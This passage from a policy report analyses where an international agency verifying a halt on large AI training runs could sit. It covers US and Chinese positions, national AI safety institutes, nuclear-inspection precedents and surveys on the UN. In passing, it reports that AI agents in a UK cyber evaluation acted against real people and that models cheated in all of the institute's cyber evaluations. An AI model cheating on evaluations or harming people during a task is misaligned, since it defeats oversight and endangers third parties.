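| Scientific panel | Inside the UN | 40 experts in a personal capacity | None | Voted against appointing its members | Voted for |
| Global Dialogue | Inside the UN | Open to all UN members | None | Rejects any move towards global governance | Wants the UN as "main channel" |
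| WAICO | Treaty organization outside the UN | 38 founding members | Treaty on cooperation, not yet in force in early November | Not a member | Founder, host and first to ratify |
| Incident channel and dialogue | Bilateral | United States and China | None made public | Yes | Yes |
| Call for an oversight body | Coalition; placement open | Twenty countries | None | No | Not reported to have joined |
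| White House accord | Domestic | AI companies | None; voluntary | Yes | No |

### China's two answers

China supports the UN but also founded WAICO, and Fu promoted both in the same speech in September. These positions look inconsistent, but they are easier to reconcile if the UN can be the "main channel" alongside others. The UN would then set broad rules, while WAICO would give developing countries training and technology. Guo's emphasis on training fits this explanation. But Xi also wanted WAICO's members to cooperate on governance rules and technical standards, which China says the UN should lead.

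Another explanation is that China favours bodies in which it has a strong position. It has a veto in the Security Council and many friends among the developing countries that make up most of the General Assembly, and it hosts WAICO's headquarters. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, drafters of a halt treaty should not assume from China's speeches about the UN that it would refuse an agency outside the UN system, since it has just founded WAICO outside that system and agreed to a bilateral channel with the United States.

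China would probably refuse an agency that looks American. Fu's complaint about small circles would clearly apply to a US-led forum like the one Altman described in July. Beijing would find it harder to object to a two-country council with an equal Chinese seat. But China has recruited dozens of developing countries to WAICO while promising them a bigger voice, and it would have to explain to them why only Beijing and Washington could vote on their training runs. A relationship agreement with the UN might make that easier to explain, so China could ask for one even if it did not much care where the agency sat.

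### How little this predicts about a halt

The bilateral channel is the best of this evidence, but it should change expectations only slightly. Suppose someone had put the chance of an American–Chinese halt in the next decade at 5% before the September summit, and that the two governments were twice as likely to set up an incident channel if they were heading for a halt as if they were not. News of the channel would raise the estimate to about 9.5%. Both starting numbers are invented, and "twice as likely" may be too high, because two countries racing each other also have good reasons to want a hotline.

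The present American administration would very likely refuse to join a UN halt agency, and critics of the UN option can quote Kratsios and Trump to show this. But Kratsios rejected a pause in the same sentence as he rejected a global structure, so moving the agency out of the UN would answer only the less important of his two objections. An American government that wanted a halt would already have changed its mind about a pause, and it might have changed its mind about the UN too.

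The present US administration dislikes the UN for reasons unrelated to AI, so it might still dislike the UN even if a sudden fright about AI led it to support a halt. It would then probably start from the channel it already has with Beijing. This is some reason to set up a halt agency outside the UN at first, at least while this administration lasts.

Better evidence could come from the channel. The two governments will have to decide what counts as an incident, and the narrowest definition would cover only agents that have already escaped or attacked someone. If they also agreed to tell each other about training runs above a certain size, that would be a first small step towards the registers and notices that a halt would need.

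## What could become of national AI safety institutes

If the United States and China agree to tell each other about large training runs, somebody will have to check what they report. Some of the people who could help already work in AI safety institutes, the national government bodies that test advanced AI models. Several have replaced "safety" in their names with "security" or "standards". The institutes are good at finding out what a finished model can do, but a halt agency would mostly need to know how much computing went into a model, which takes different skills. Most of the institutes also have no legal power to make a company show them anything.

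### The institutes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest of the national institutes. It opened in 2023 and is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

In the AI Security Institute's latest test, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished.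 The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Few governments could build a test that hard, or one that separates successive models so clearly, although the institute had expected models to keep failing it for much longer.

The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release and with its cyber safeguards switched off. The institute needed OpenAI's consent for this. Its *Updates on AISI's work* describes its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Under that arrangement, a developer with a banned model would not offer it for testing.

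Developers give up this control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2026 the institute tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On cyber tasks they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The American institute is in much worse shape. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The centre has stopped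 publishing its assessments of AI systems, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI, the US centre housed in the standards institute NIST, is still operating. NIST is taking comments on one of the centre's draft guides until February 2027. The centre's access to models depends on developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed too (ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

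Only the EU AI Office has strong legal powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or they learn that it will. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power, through the office, to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers. The reporting threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's limit on training, so a developer could finish a run the draft bans without having to notify the Commission.

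For the smaller bodies in the table, the figures date from 2024 and 2025 and give only a rough idea of their present size.

| Body | Staff and budget | Legal powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Largest government testing team; about $80 million a year | None | Voluntary agreements; some models before release |
| US CAISSI | Small staff; $10 million a year | None | Voluntary agreements with five leading developers |
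| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and seek fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | By law, for general-purpose models sold in the EU |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | A few dozen staff | None | Company consent, or open models |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for the university centre that houses it | None | Company consent, or open models |
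| Korea AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Company consent, or open models |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | None | Company consent, or open models |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Network of universities and other partners with a small central budget | None | Company consent, or open models |
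| China AI Safety and Development Association | Association of existing research bodies, including Tsinghua University | None of its own; the Cyberspace Administration reviews public chatbots | Members' own models, or open models |

### A network without China

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. In February 2025, China launched its own association, which it presents as its counterpart to the institutes.

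In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The new name matched a narrower focus on the science of testing. It probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, and the United States was still a member in July 2026.

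The members' joint tests have taught them more about testing than about particular models. In the first, in November 2024, Britain, Singapore and the United States all tested the same Meta model, and small differences in method changed the scores. In the second, which covered ten languages, safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check AI graders' marks. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. It again dealt mostly with method, such as how much an agent's score depends on its settings and number of attempts.

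If three friendly governments can get different scores from the same model, hostile governments will certainly argue over a halt agency's test results. The network published its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, which should help. But no Chinese institute has taken part in any of this work, and a halt agency could not rely on methods that China did not help write.

### Merging the institutes into the agency

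The most ambitious plan would turn the national institutes' testers into international inspectors. The founding governments would first lend staff to the agency, then transfer equipment and test questions, and finally close or shrink the institutes.

Six European countries did something similar when they founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community, in 1958. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and can enter civil nuclear sites in every member state. The Commission can punish a company directly, for example by withdrawing its nuclear material. Under an agreement in force since 1977, Euratom and the IAEA share the inspection work, but the IAEA still draws its own conclusions.

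When Britain left Euratom along with the EU, its domestic nuclear regulator had to recruit and train inspectors to run a national system from January 2021. A country that had merged its AI institute into a halt agency would likewise have to rebuild its testing staff if it left or the agency collapsed, and it might need them within weeks.

Argentina and Brazil found a lighter arrangement that is better suited to two rivals. Each had secretly developed uranium enrichment, and in 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Most keep their jobs at home and join ABACC only for missions. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

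American and Chinese specialists could inspect each other's data centres, as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites through their joint agency, ABACC. But Argentina and Brazil had been exchanging nuclear visits for several years before they founded ABACC, and both had returned to civilian rule by then. The United States and China have no similar history of visits to build on.

A full merger would also leave governments short of advice they would still need. People could keep using existing models during a halt, and those models can already break into well-defended networks. Britain would want somebody in London who understood them. Lending staff to the halt agency for two or three years at a time looks better than closing the institute.

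### National authorities that report to the agency

In the second future, each country has its own authority, which keeps the records while the agency checks them. Nuclear inspection works this way in most of the world. Under the standard NPT safeguards agreement, each state must maintain a national system that accounts for its nuclear material. Applied to chips, the procedure would be:

1. A national law requires companies to register large clusters and get approval for large training runs.
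2. The national authority visits sites, corrects errors and keeps the register.
3. It sends the register and any changes to the agency on a fixed schedule.
4. The agency's inspectors count a sample of the chips themselves and compare the results with the register.
5. If the numbers differ, the authority has to explain why, and the agency can ask for a further inspection.

The fourth step is essential. The NPT safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to consider how effective a national system is, but also to make independent measurements. A country with a well-run authority faces fewer disruptions but is still inspected.

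Somebody in each country has to compile the register of clusters that the MIRI draft requires, but it need not be the safety institute. The EU AI Office already has the powers and could do the job for Europe if EU law covered smaller training runs. In Britain and the United States, a customs or export control office would know more about chips than the safety institutes' testers do.

### Accredited laboratories

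An institute could instead analyse evidence for the agency without inspecting anybody. The OPCW relies on designated laboratories in countries including Britain, China, India, Singapore and the United States. To stay designated, a laboratory must keep passing proficiency tests on samples whose contents the organizers know. At least two designated laboratories must analyse each sample that inspectors send away.

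To help verify a halt, the agency could first test institutes on chip logs created from known activity, with a banned training run hidden among ordinary customer traffic. Institutes that found the run would receive real logs. Two institutes in different countries would analyze each set without knowing the other's answer, and neither would come from the country under suspicion.

Most institutes would need new skills to pass, because reading chip logs is different from questioning a chatbot. But they have secure computers and people who know how training works. Working from logs would also be safer than running a seized model. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused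 its riskiest tests and resumed most of them about two months later, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

Accreditation does not end political disputes. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, laboratories designated by the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical. The OPCW had to explain that it had put traces of that chemical's precursor into a control sample to test the laboratory. A halt agency should expect a government to use the agency's quality checks against it, and could publish the design of those checks in advance.

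The idea has some support outside the halt debate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose, and calls for an independent body to accredit evaluators.

### Independent bodies that check the agency

The fourth possibility is to keep the institutes outside the agency so that they can tell their governments whether it is doing its job. The nuclear test-ban treaty allows this kind of check. Monitoring stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to members' national data centres, where specialists can repeat the analysis. The treaty leaves it to governments, not the Vienna centre, to judge whether a country has tested a bomb.

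A halt agency could share summaries of power use and chip activity with the institutes in the same way. If the agency overlooked a suspicious pattern, or its head came under pressure to ignore one, an institute in Seoul or Ottawa might still notice. This would protect against capture of the agency better than any clause about its independence.

Chip data are much more sensitive than seismic readings because they can reveal trade secrets. Governments would probably agree to share daily totals for each site but not full logs, and totals might not show a banned run split across several sites. Small countries would also need help interpreting the data, since their governments may have nobody who can do it.

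### A British company goes over the limit

Suppose a British company starts a nine-day training run on 10,000 H100 chips at 40% of full speed. The run passes the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about three days and would finish at roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP. On day four, an engineer secretly gives the company's records to the British institute, leaving five days for somebody to stop the run.

After a merger, the person who receives the records works for the agency. The Director-General learns of them that evening, and other governments learn of them on day five if the treaty requires notice within 24 hours. The agency has no police, so it must ask Britain to shut the run down.

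**With a national authority,** the institute tells a minister on day four, and the government can send officials to the data centre that night if its law allows. This is the fastest way to stop the run, but other countries may find out later than they would under any other arrangement. Under the IAEA's standard rules, a state reports routine changes in its nuclear stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so a report can come two months after the change. The state must report a suspected loss "without delay", but it decides when it has grounds for suspicion. A minister who wants to protect a national champion could keep asking for more evidence until day nine.

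**As an accredited laboratory,** the British institute would never receive logs from a British site. It would have a duty to pass on the engineer's records only if its contract with the agency required it. If inspectors had collected the logs, they would send them to laboratories in, say, Canada and Singapore. If the analysis took two days, the agency would have the results on day six. The OPCW gives laboratories 15 days in its proficiency tests, and an analysis that took that long would finish well after the run had ended.

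**As an independent checker,** the institute reports what it finds to the British government, which funds it. The halt agency learns of it only when Britain chooses to share it. But American and Chinese institutes would see the same daily power figures and might already have asked why a site had been running at full power since Monday.

| Future | First to know | Agency knows | Other governments know | Main danger |
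|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Agency, day 4 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Britain is slow to act on a request |
| National authority | British minister, day 4 | Day 5 with a 24-hour rule; up to two months on the routine nuclear schedule | After the agency | The minister conceals it |
| Accredited laboratory | Two foreign institutes, about day 6 | Day 6 | Day 7 | The agency never collected the logs |
| Independent checker | British government, day 4 | When Britain reports it | Possibly day 5, from shared data | Nobody has a duty to tell the agency |

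The best arrangement for this case would be a law requiring the head of the institute to notify the minister and the agency at the same time, without asking permission. The minister could then act at once but could not hide the violation. The law would also have to protect the engineer and the institute's staff from dismissal or prosecution under official secrets rules.

Current practice falls well short of this. On 29 November 2026 the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The public learned of the warning quickly because the government wanted it known. In Washington, similar assessments stopped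 appearing, and Congress had to ask why.

### Can testers help enforce a ban?

CAISSI's mandate gives the best reason to doubt that national institutes would be loyal to an international agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists among the centre's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre's staff would see a halt agency that Washington had not joined as a source of such regulation. An American government that signed a halt treaty would presumably rewrite the mandate, but the centre would still answer to the president. The nuclear bodies address this problem by never relying on one country's word. Independent counts, foreign inspectors and second laboratories would do the same for AI, though they would take some extra money and time.

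A more immediate problem is that the institutes depend on companies for access and sometimes for the tests themselves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale AI, a private company, built the first benchmark under its research partnership with the American centre, a set of 600 chemistry questions. A halt treaty could legally require companies to admit testers, who now need their consent. But if Britain announced that its institute would police a ban before Parliament had given it the power to compel access, companies could stop cooperating the same day, and the institute could not force them to resume.

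Some of the institutes' staff may not want the job. They joined to study AI systems, and some probably hope to work at AI companies later. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the British institute as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute's tests also cannot show that a model is safe to build, as it acknowledged in a statement that Scholefield and colleagues quote. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

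This matters less for a halt than for ordinary regulation, because a limit on computing does not require anyone to certify that a model is safe. The testers would be more useful for keeping the limit up to date. If they found that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could do what had taken 10²⁴ the year before, the agency would have good evidence that its limit was too loose. This work suits their scientific habits and does not require them to punish anyone.

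Secrecy is harder to deal with. An institute that knows the layout of a rival's data centres is useful to its own country's spies, but outsiders will find it hard to trust an institute that publishes nothing. The Canadian institute has argued in a network publication that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. This is a sensible rule for published tests. For chip logs, the agency could also remove company names and locations before sending them out, although an expert might recognize a very large cluster from its size alone.

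### Which institutes each placement lets in

**A specialized agency** could draw on institutes in every member state. The WHO works this way with hundreds of outside "collaborating centres", which keep their own staff and budgets. China's association could join without Beijing entering a network its rivals founded. The current US administration would probably keep CAISI out. Taiwan's experts could take part only through a side agreement.

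**An autonomous treaty organization** would take institutes from the countries that had joined the treaty. It could also make a regional agreement with the EU AI Office, as the IAEA did with Euratom, so that one body kept the register for 27 countries. The drafters would have to provide for this, because a treaty open only to states would leave out the institution with the strongest legal powers over AI developers. (Specialized agencies can admit the EU too. The UN's food and agriculture agency did so in 1991.)

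**A club** could start with the existing network, which already has ten members and shared methods. The United States has stayed in that network while rejecting the UN's role in AI, so it may accept technical cooperation more easily in a small group than in a UN body. But China is not a member, and renaming the network again would not make China trust it. A US–China club would need a new pairing between CAISI and a Chinese body. The British or Singaporean institute could serve as a third laboratory when the two disagreed. Britain's is more skilled, but China would accept Singapore's more easily.

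## What surveys say about who should govern AI

Surveys find that large majorities favour international rules for AI, but that support for the United Nations is weaker and more divided. These surveys are little direct help in deciding whether a halt agency should sit inside or outside the UN, because pollsters have mostly asked about AI regulation in general or about the UN in general.

### Support for international rules

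The widest of these surveys is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The researchers asked who should regulate AI systems, and people could agree with any or all of five answers:

- international law and regulation (76% agreed)
- industry, government and regulators together (71%)
- the government or existing regulators (69%)
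- the industry that develops or uses AI (65%)
- a dedicated, independent AI regulator (64%)

International law had majority support in every country, from 60% to 86%. But its lead over the other options was small, and most people also agreed that the industry should regulate AI. Only 70% thought AI regulation was needed, fewer than the 76% who wanted it from international law, so some people probably agreed with whatever they were offered. And 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. The 76% figure is therefore good evidence that people are concerned about AI, but weak evidence that they have a considered preference for any institution. None of the five options mentioned the UN.

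Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports that they tended to trust their own country most. Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. This is a problem for the council of the United States and China that Scher and colleagues propose, since neither member has the trust of most people elsewhere. But Pew asked about each power separately, and people might trust the two more if each were checking the other.

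Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute that publishes a yearly index of AI trends. That is the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%.

In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a specific option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Those who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose the multinational partnership, while those more worried about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards the US government or private firms.

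A "multinational partnership" could mean a UN agency, a group of American allies or a pact with China. In the same survey, 72% of respondents rated their concern about China leading in AI at six or more out of ten, so many of them may have pictured a partnership without China, which could not make a halt work.

Only one of these surveys asked about the UN as a manager of AI, and it is old. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 poll of 2,000 American adults. Each person rated a few organizations chosen at random, so between 700 and 850 people rated each one. In the full results (Centre for the Governance of AI, *Appendix B*), 29% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the UN to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 27% for the US federal government, 42% for technology companies and 37% for "an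 intergovernmental research organization (e.g., CERN)", the European physics laboratory.

The gap between the UN and the CERN-like body is too large to be due to chance. It mildly supports a technical agency with its own identity, which an autonomous treaty organization would have. But CERN does not inspect anyone, 18% of respondents had no opinion of such a body, and the survey predates ChatGPT by more than four years.

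### Support for a pause

American polls from autumn 2026 show that many people want to restrain AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

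These results are compatible, because someone can want to ban superintelligence but continue developing other AI. The wording of the questions still matters a lot, because a person who doesn't want OpenAI to build a superintelligence might accept one built by the Pentagon, and a question only about companies wouldn't measure that.

The bill is also domestic legislation. A voter in Texas could want Congress to ban superintelligence and still object to foreign inspectors in a local data centre, whoever employed them. Campaigners can fairly cite these polls as evidence of public support for restraint, but not for a treaty, and still less for a UN agency.

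### How people rate the UN

The newest broad evidence is Pew Research Center's *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (2026), based on 45,658 interviews between February and May. In the median country, 55% had a favourable view of the UN and 37% an unfavourable one. Pew Research Center (2025) reported a median of 61%, but for a different set of 25 countries. Comparing each country with its own earlier results is more reliable, and on that measure favourable views fell in ten countries and rose only in Sri Lanka.

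Opinion of the UN varies among the countries whose cooperation a halt would need to control the chip supply. The UN had favourable ratings from 61% of respondents in South Korea and 60% in the Netherlands, but only 36% in Japan. China was not among the 37 countries surveyed.

In the United States the total was 54%, with 76% of liberals and 35% of conservatives favourable. Other pollsters have asked about party, and the answers change with the question:

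| Question to Americans | Year | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the UN (Pew) | 2026 | 54% | 76% of liberals | 35% of conservatives |
| Favourable view of the UN (Napolitan News Service, voters only) | 2026 | 57% | 73% | 44% |
| US should be more willing to decide within the UN, even if it must accept a policy that is not its first choice (Chicago Council) | 2025 | 66% | 83% | About 40% |
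| UN does a good job on the problems it faces (Gallup) | 2025 | 32% | – | – |
| Confidence in the UN to manage AI (Zhang and Dafoe) | 2018 | 29% | – | – |

The party figures come from Napolitan News Service (2026) and from a report in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, on the Chicago Council's survey. Semafor's *Americans think UN is doing a poor job, poll shows* (2025) gives the Gallup result and adds that Republicans were much more negative than Democrats.

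Many Americans evidently like the idea of the UN more than its performance, and people elsewhere may feel the same. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, found that most wanted countries to cooperate even if it meant compromising on some national interests. According to Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters*, 58% of them trusted the UN. Reuters gave its 2025 article on the same poll a less favorable headline, *Poll shows huge support for global cooperation, but failing grades for UN*.

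Support for international cooperation in general may now be recovering. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports that support rose after several years of decline, based on a survey of 22,000 people in 31 countries. However, one of its three measures is whether people feel more like citizens of the world than of their own country, which is very different from whether they would accept an inspectorate.

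Republican opinion matters most for a halt treaty, because a treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate. Republican voters are much less positive about the UN than Democrats, but they split 44% to 47% in the Napolitan poll, far from the Trump administration's blanket rejection. Tying a halt treaty to the UN would probably reduce Republican support for it, but these polls cannot show by how much, because respondents were not weighing the UN against a danger from AI.

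### What random assignment adds

Someone who rejects "a UN agency to halt AI" might dislike the UN, the halt or the expense, and a plain poll cannot show which. Researchers can separate these reasons with a conjoint experiment, in which they show people pairs of proposals with randomly chosen features and ask which they prefer. Because the features are random, a consistent difference in how often people choose proposals with and without a feature must come from that feature.

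Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on AI regulation in December 2025. They recruited 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals. The proposals differed in their aim (safety or innovation), in who wrote the rules (governments or technology firms) and in whether the rules were national or international.

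A proposal's aim had the largest effect on whether people chose it. Focusing a proposal on safety raised the chance that people chose it by about 12 percentage points, while making it international raised that chance by only about three. People in five of the countries surveyed preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

Majorities in both the United States and China supported international law in the Melbourne–KPMG survey, which let people agree with every option. When the experiment made people choose, international law's advantage disappeared in one country and reversed in the other. The experiment is the better guide to what people would give up for international rules, and it suggests they would give up little.

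Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted the UN had only a slightly stronger preference for international rules than people who didn't. The two attitudes therefore seem fairly separate, which is another reason not to count support for international rules as support for the UN.

Their proposals did not specify which international body would be in charge, who would belong to it or how it would vote. Experiments on other subjects have varied some of these features:

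- **Membership.** Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested climate agreements in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, in work published in 2013. Support rose when more countries took part, when costs were lower, and when the agreement included a small penalty for missing targets.
- **Representation and authority.** Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera tested designs for a reformed UN in six countries, including China and the United States (2022). People mostly wanted to keep or increase the UN's authority, but their preferences depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence.
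- **Endorsement.** Joseph Grieco and three colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical military intervention (2011). Backing from the UN Security Council or NATO could raise support for it.

None of these experiments tested a halt agency, but they offer some hints. The climate result suggests that voters would like a halt better if many countries joined, whatever the voting rules. The UN result suggests that Americans and Chinese might each like a council on which their own country had a veto. And if endorsement is what reassures people, a club could get some of the UN's public appeal by asking the Security Council to approve it, without joining the UN system.

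### Citizens, leaders and governments

Governments sign treaties, and their leaders may think differently from voters. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared citizens' confidence in six international organizations, including the UN, the WHO and the ICC, with that of leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society. They covered Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Overall, leaders had more confidence than citizens. The gap reflected differences in social status, political values, identification with the wider world and trust in institutions at home.

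Diplomats who draft a halt treaty may therefore overestimate how much the UN's name will reassure the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between elite respondents and others in their views on national versus international AI rules, but they defined "elite" as well-paid, highly educated professionals and managers, few of whom will negotiate a treaty.

Official policy differs from public opinion in both leading AI countries. The US government rejects global governance of AI, while Americans in the experiment showed no preference between national and global governance. China's government wants the UN to be the main channel, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The gap in China may be smaller than it looks, because the government could want the UN to set broad principles while regulating Chinese companies itself.

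Answers from China also need more caution than the rest. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% in list experiments, where people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones. A conjoint experiment gives respondents some of the same protection, since nobody can tell which feature decided a choice. But respondents may still have seen "government authorities" and "national level" as the safe answers.

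About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a deliberately hard attention check. Excluding them made the measured preferences slightly stronger, so inattention probably hid some of the effect rather than creating it.

### An experiment on the three placements

Researchers could test the placements directly at modest cost. Everyone would first read the same short description of a halt, including what it would ban and what inspectors could do. They would then compare five pairs of agencies with these features chosen at random:

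- **Placement:** a specialized agency, an autonomous treaty organization with a UN agreement, or a club.
- **Votes on the training limit:** the United States and China only, a fifteen-seat council, or all members.
- **Membership at the start:** the United States and China alone, those two with twenty others, or nearly every country.
- **Inspectors:** international staff, or Americans and Chinese checking each other.

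One version of the questionnaire would name the United Nations and another would describe the same arrangements without naming it, to separate dislike of the UN from dislike of the arrangements themselves.

The researchers would need about 4,400 judgements of each placement to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two placements. If each person judged ten agencies, they would need roughly 1,300 people in each country for each version, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar. To measure Republicans separately, they would need to add the same number of Republicans. China would be the hardest place to run the study because a survey company there might refuse to ask about foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

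A second sample of legislators, their staff and former negotiators would be small but at least as useful. If mentioning the UN reduced support by ten points among Republicans and not at all among other groups, drafters would have a good reason to choose a loose tie to the UN, like the OPCW's. If it reduced support by only one or two points, they could disregard public opinion when deciding where to place the agency.
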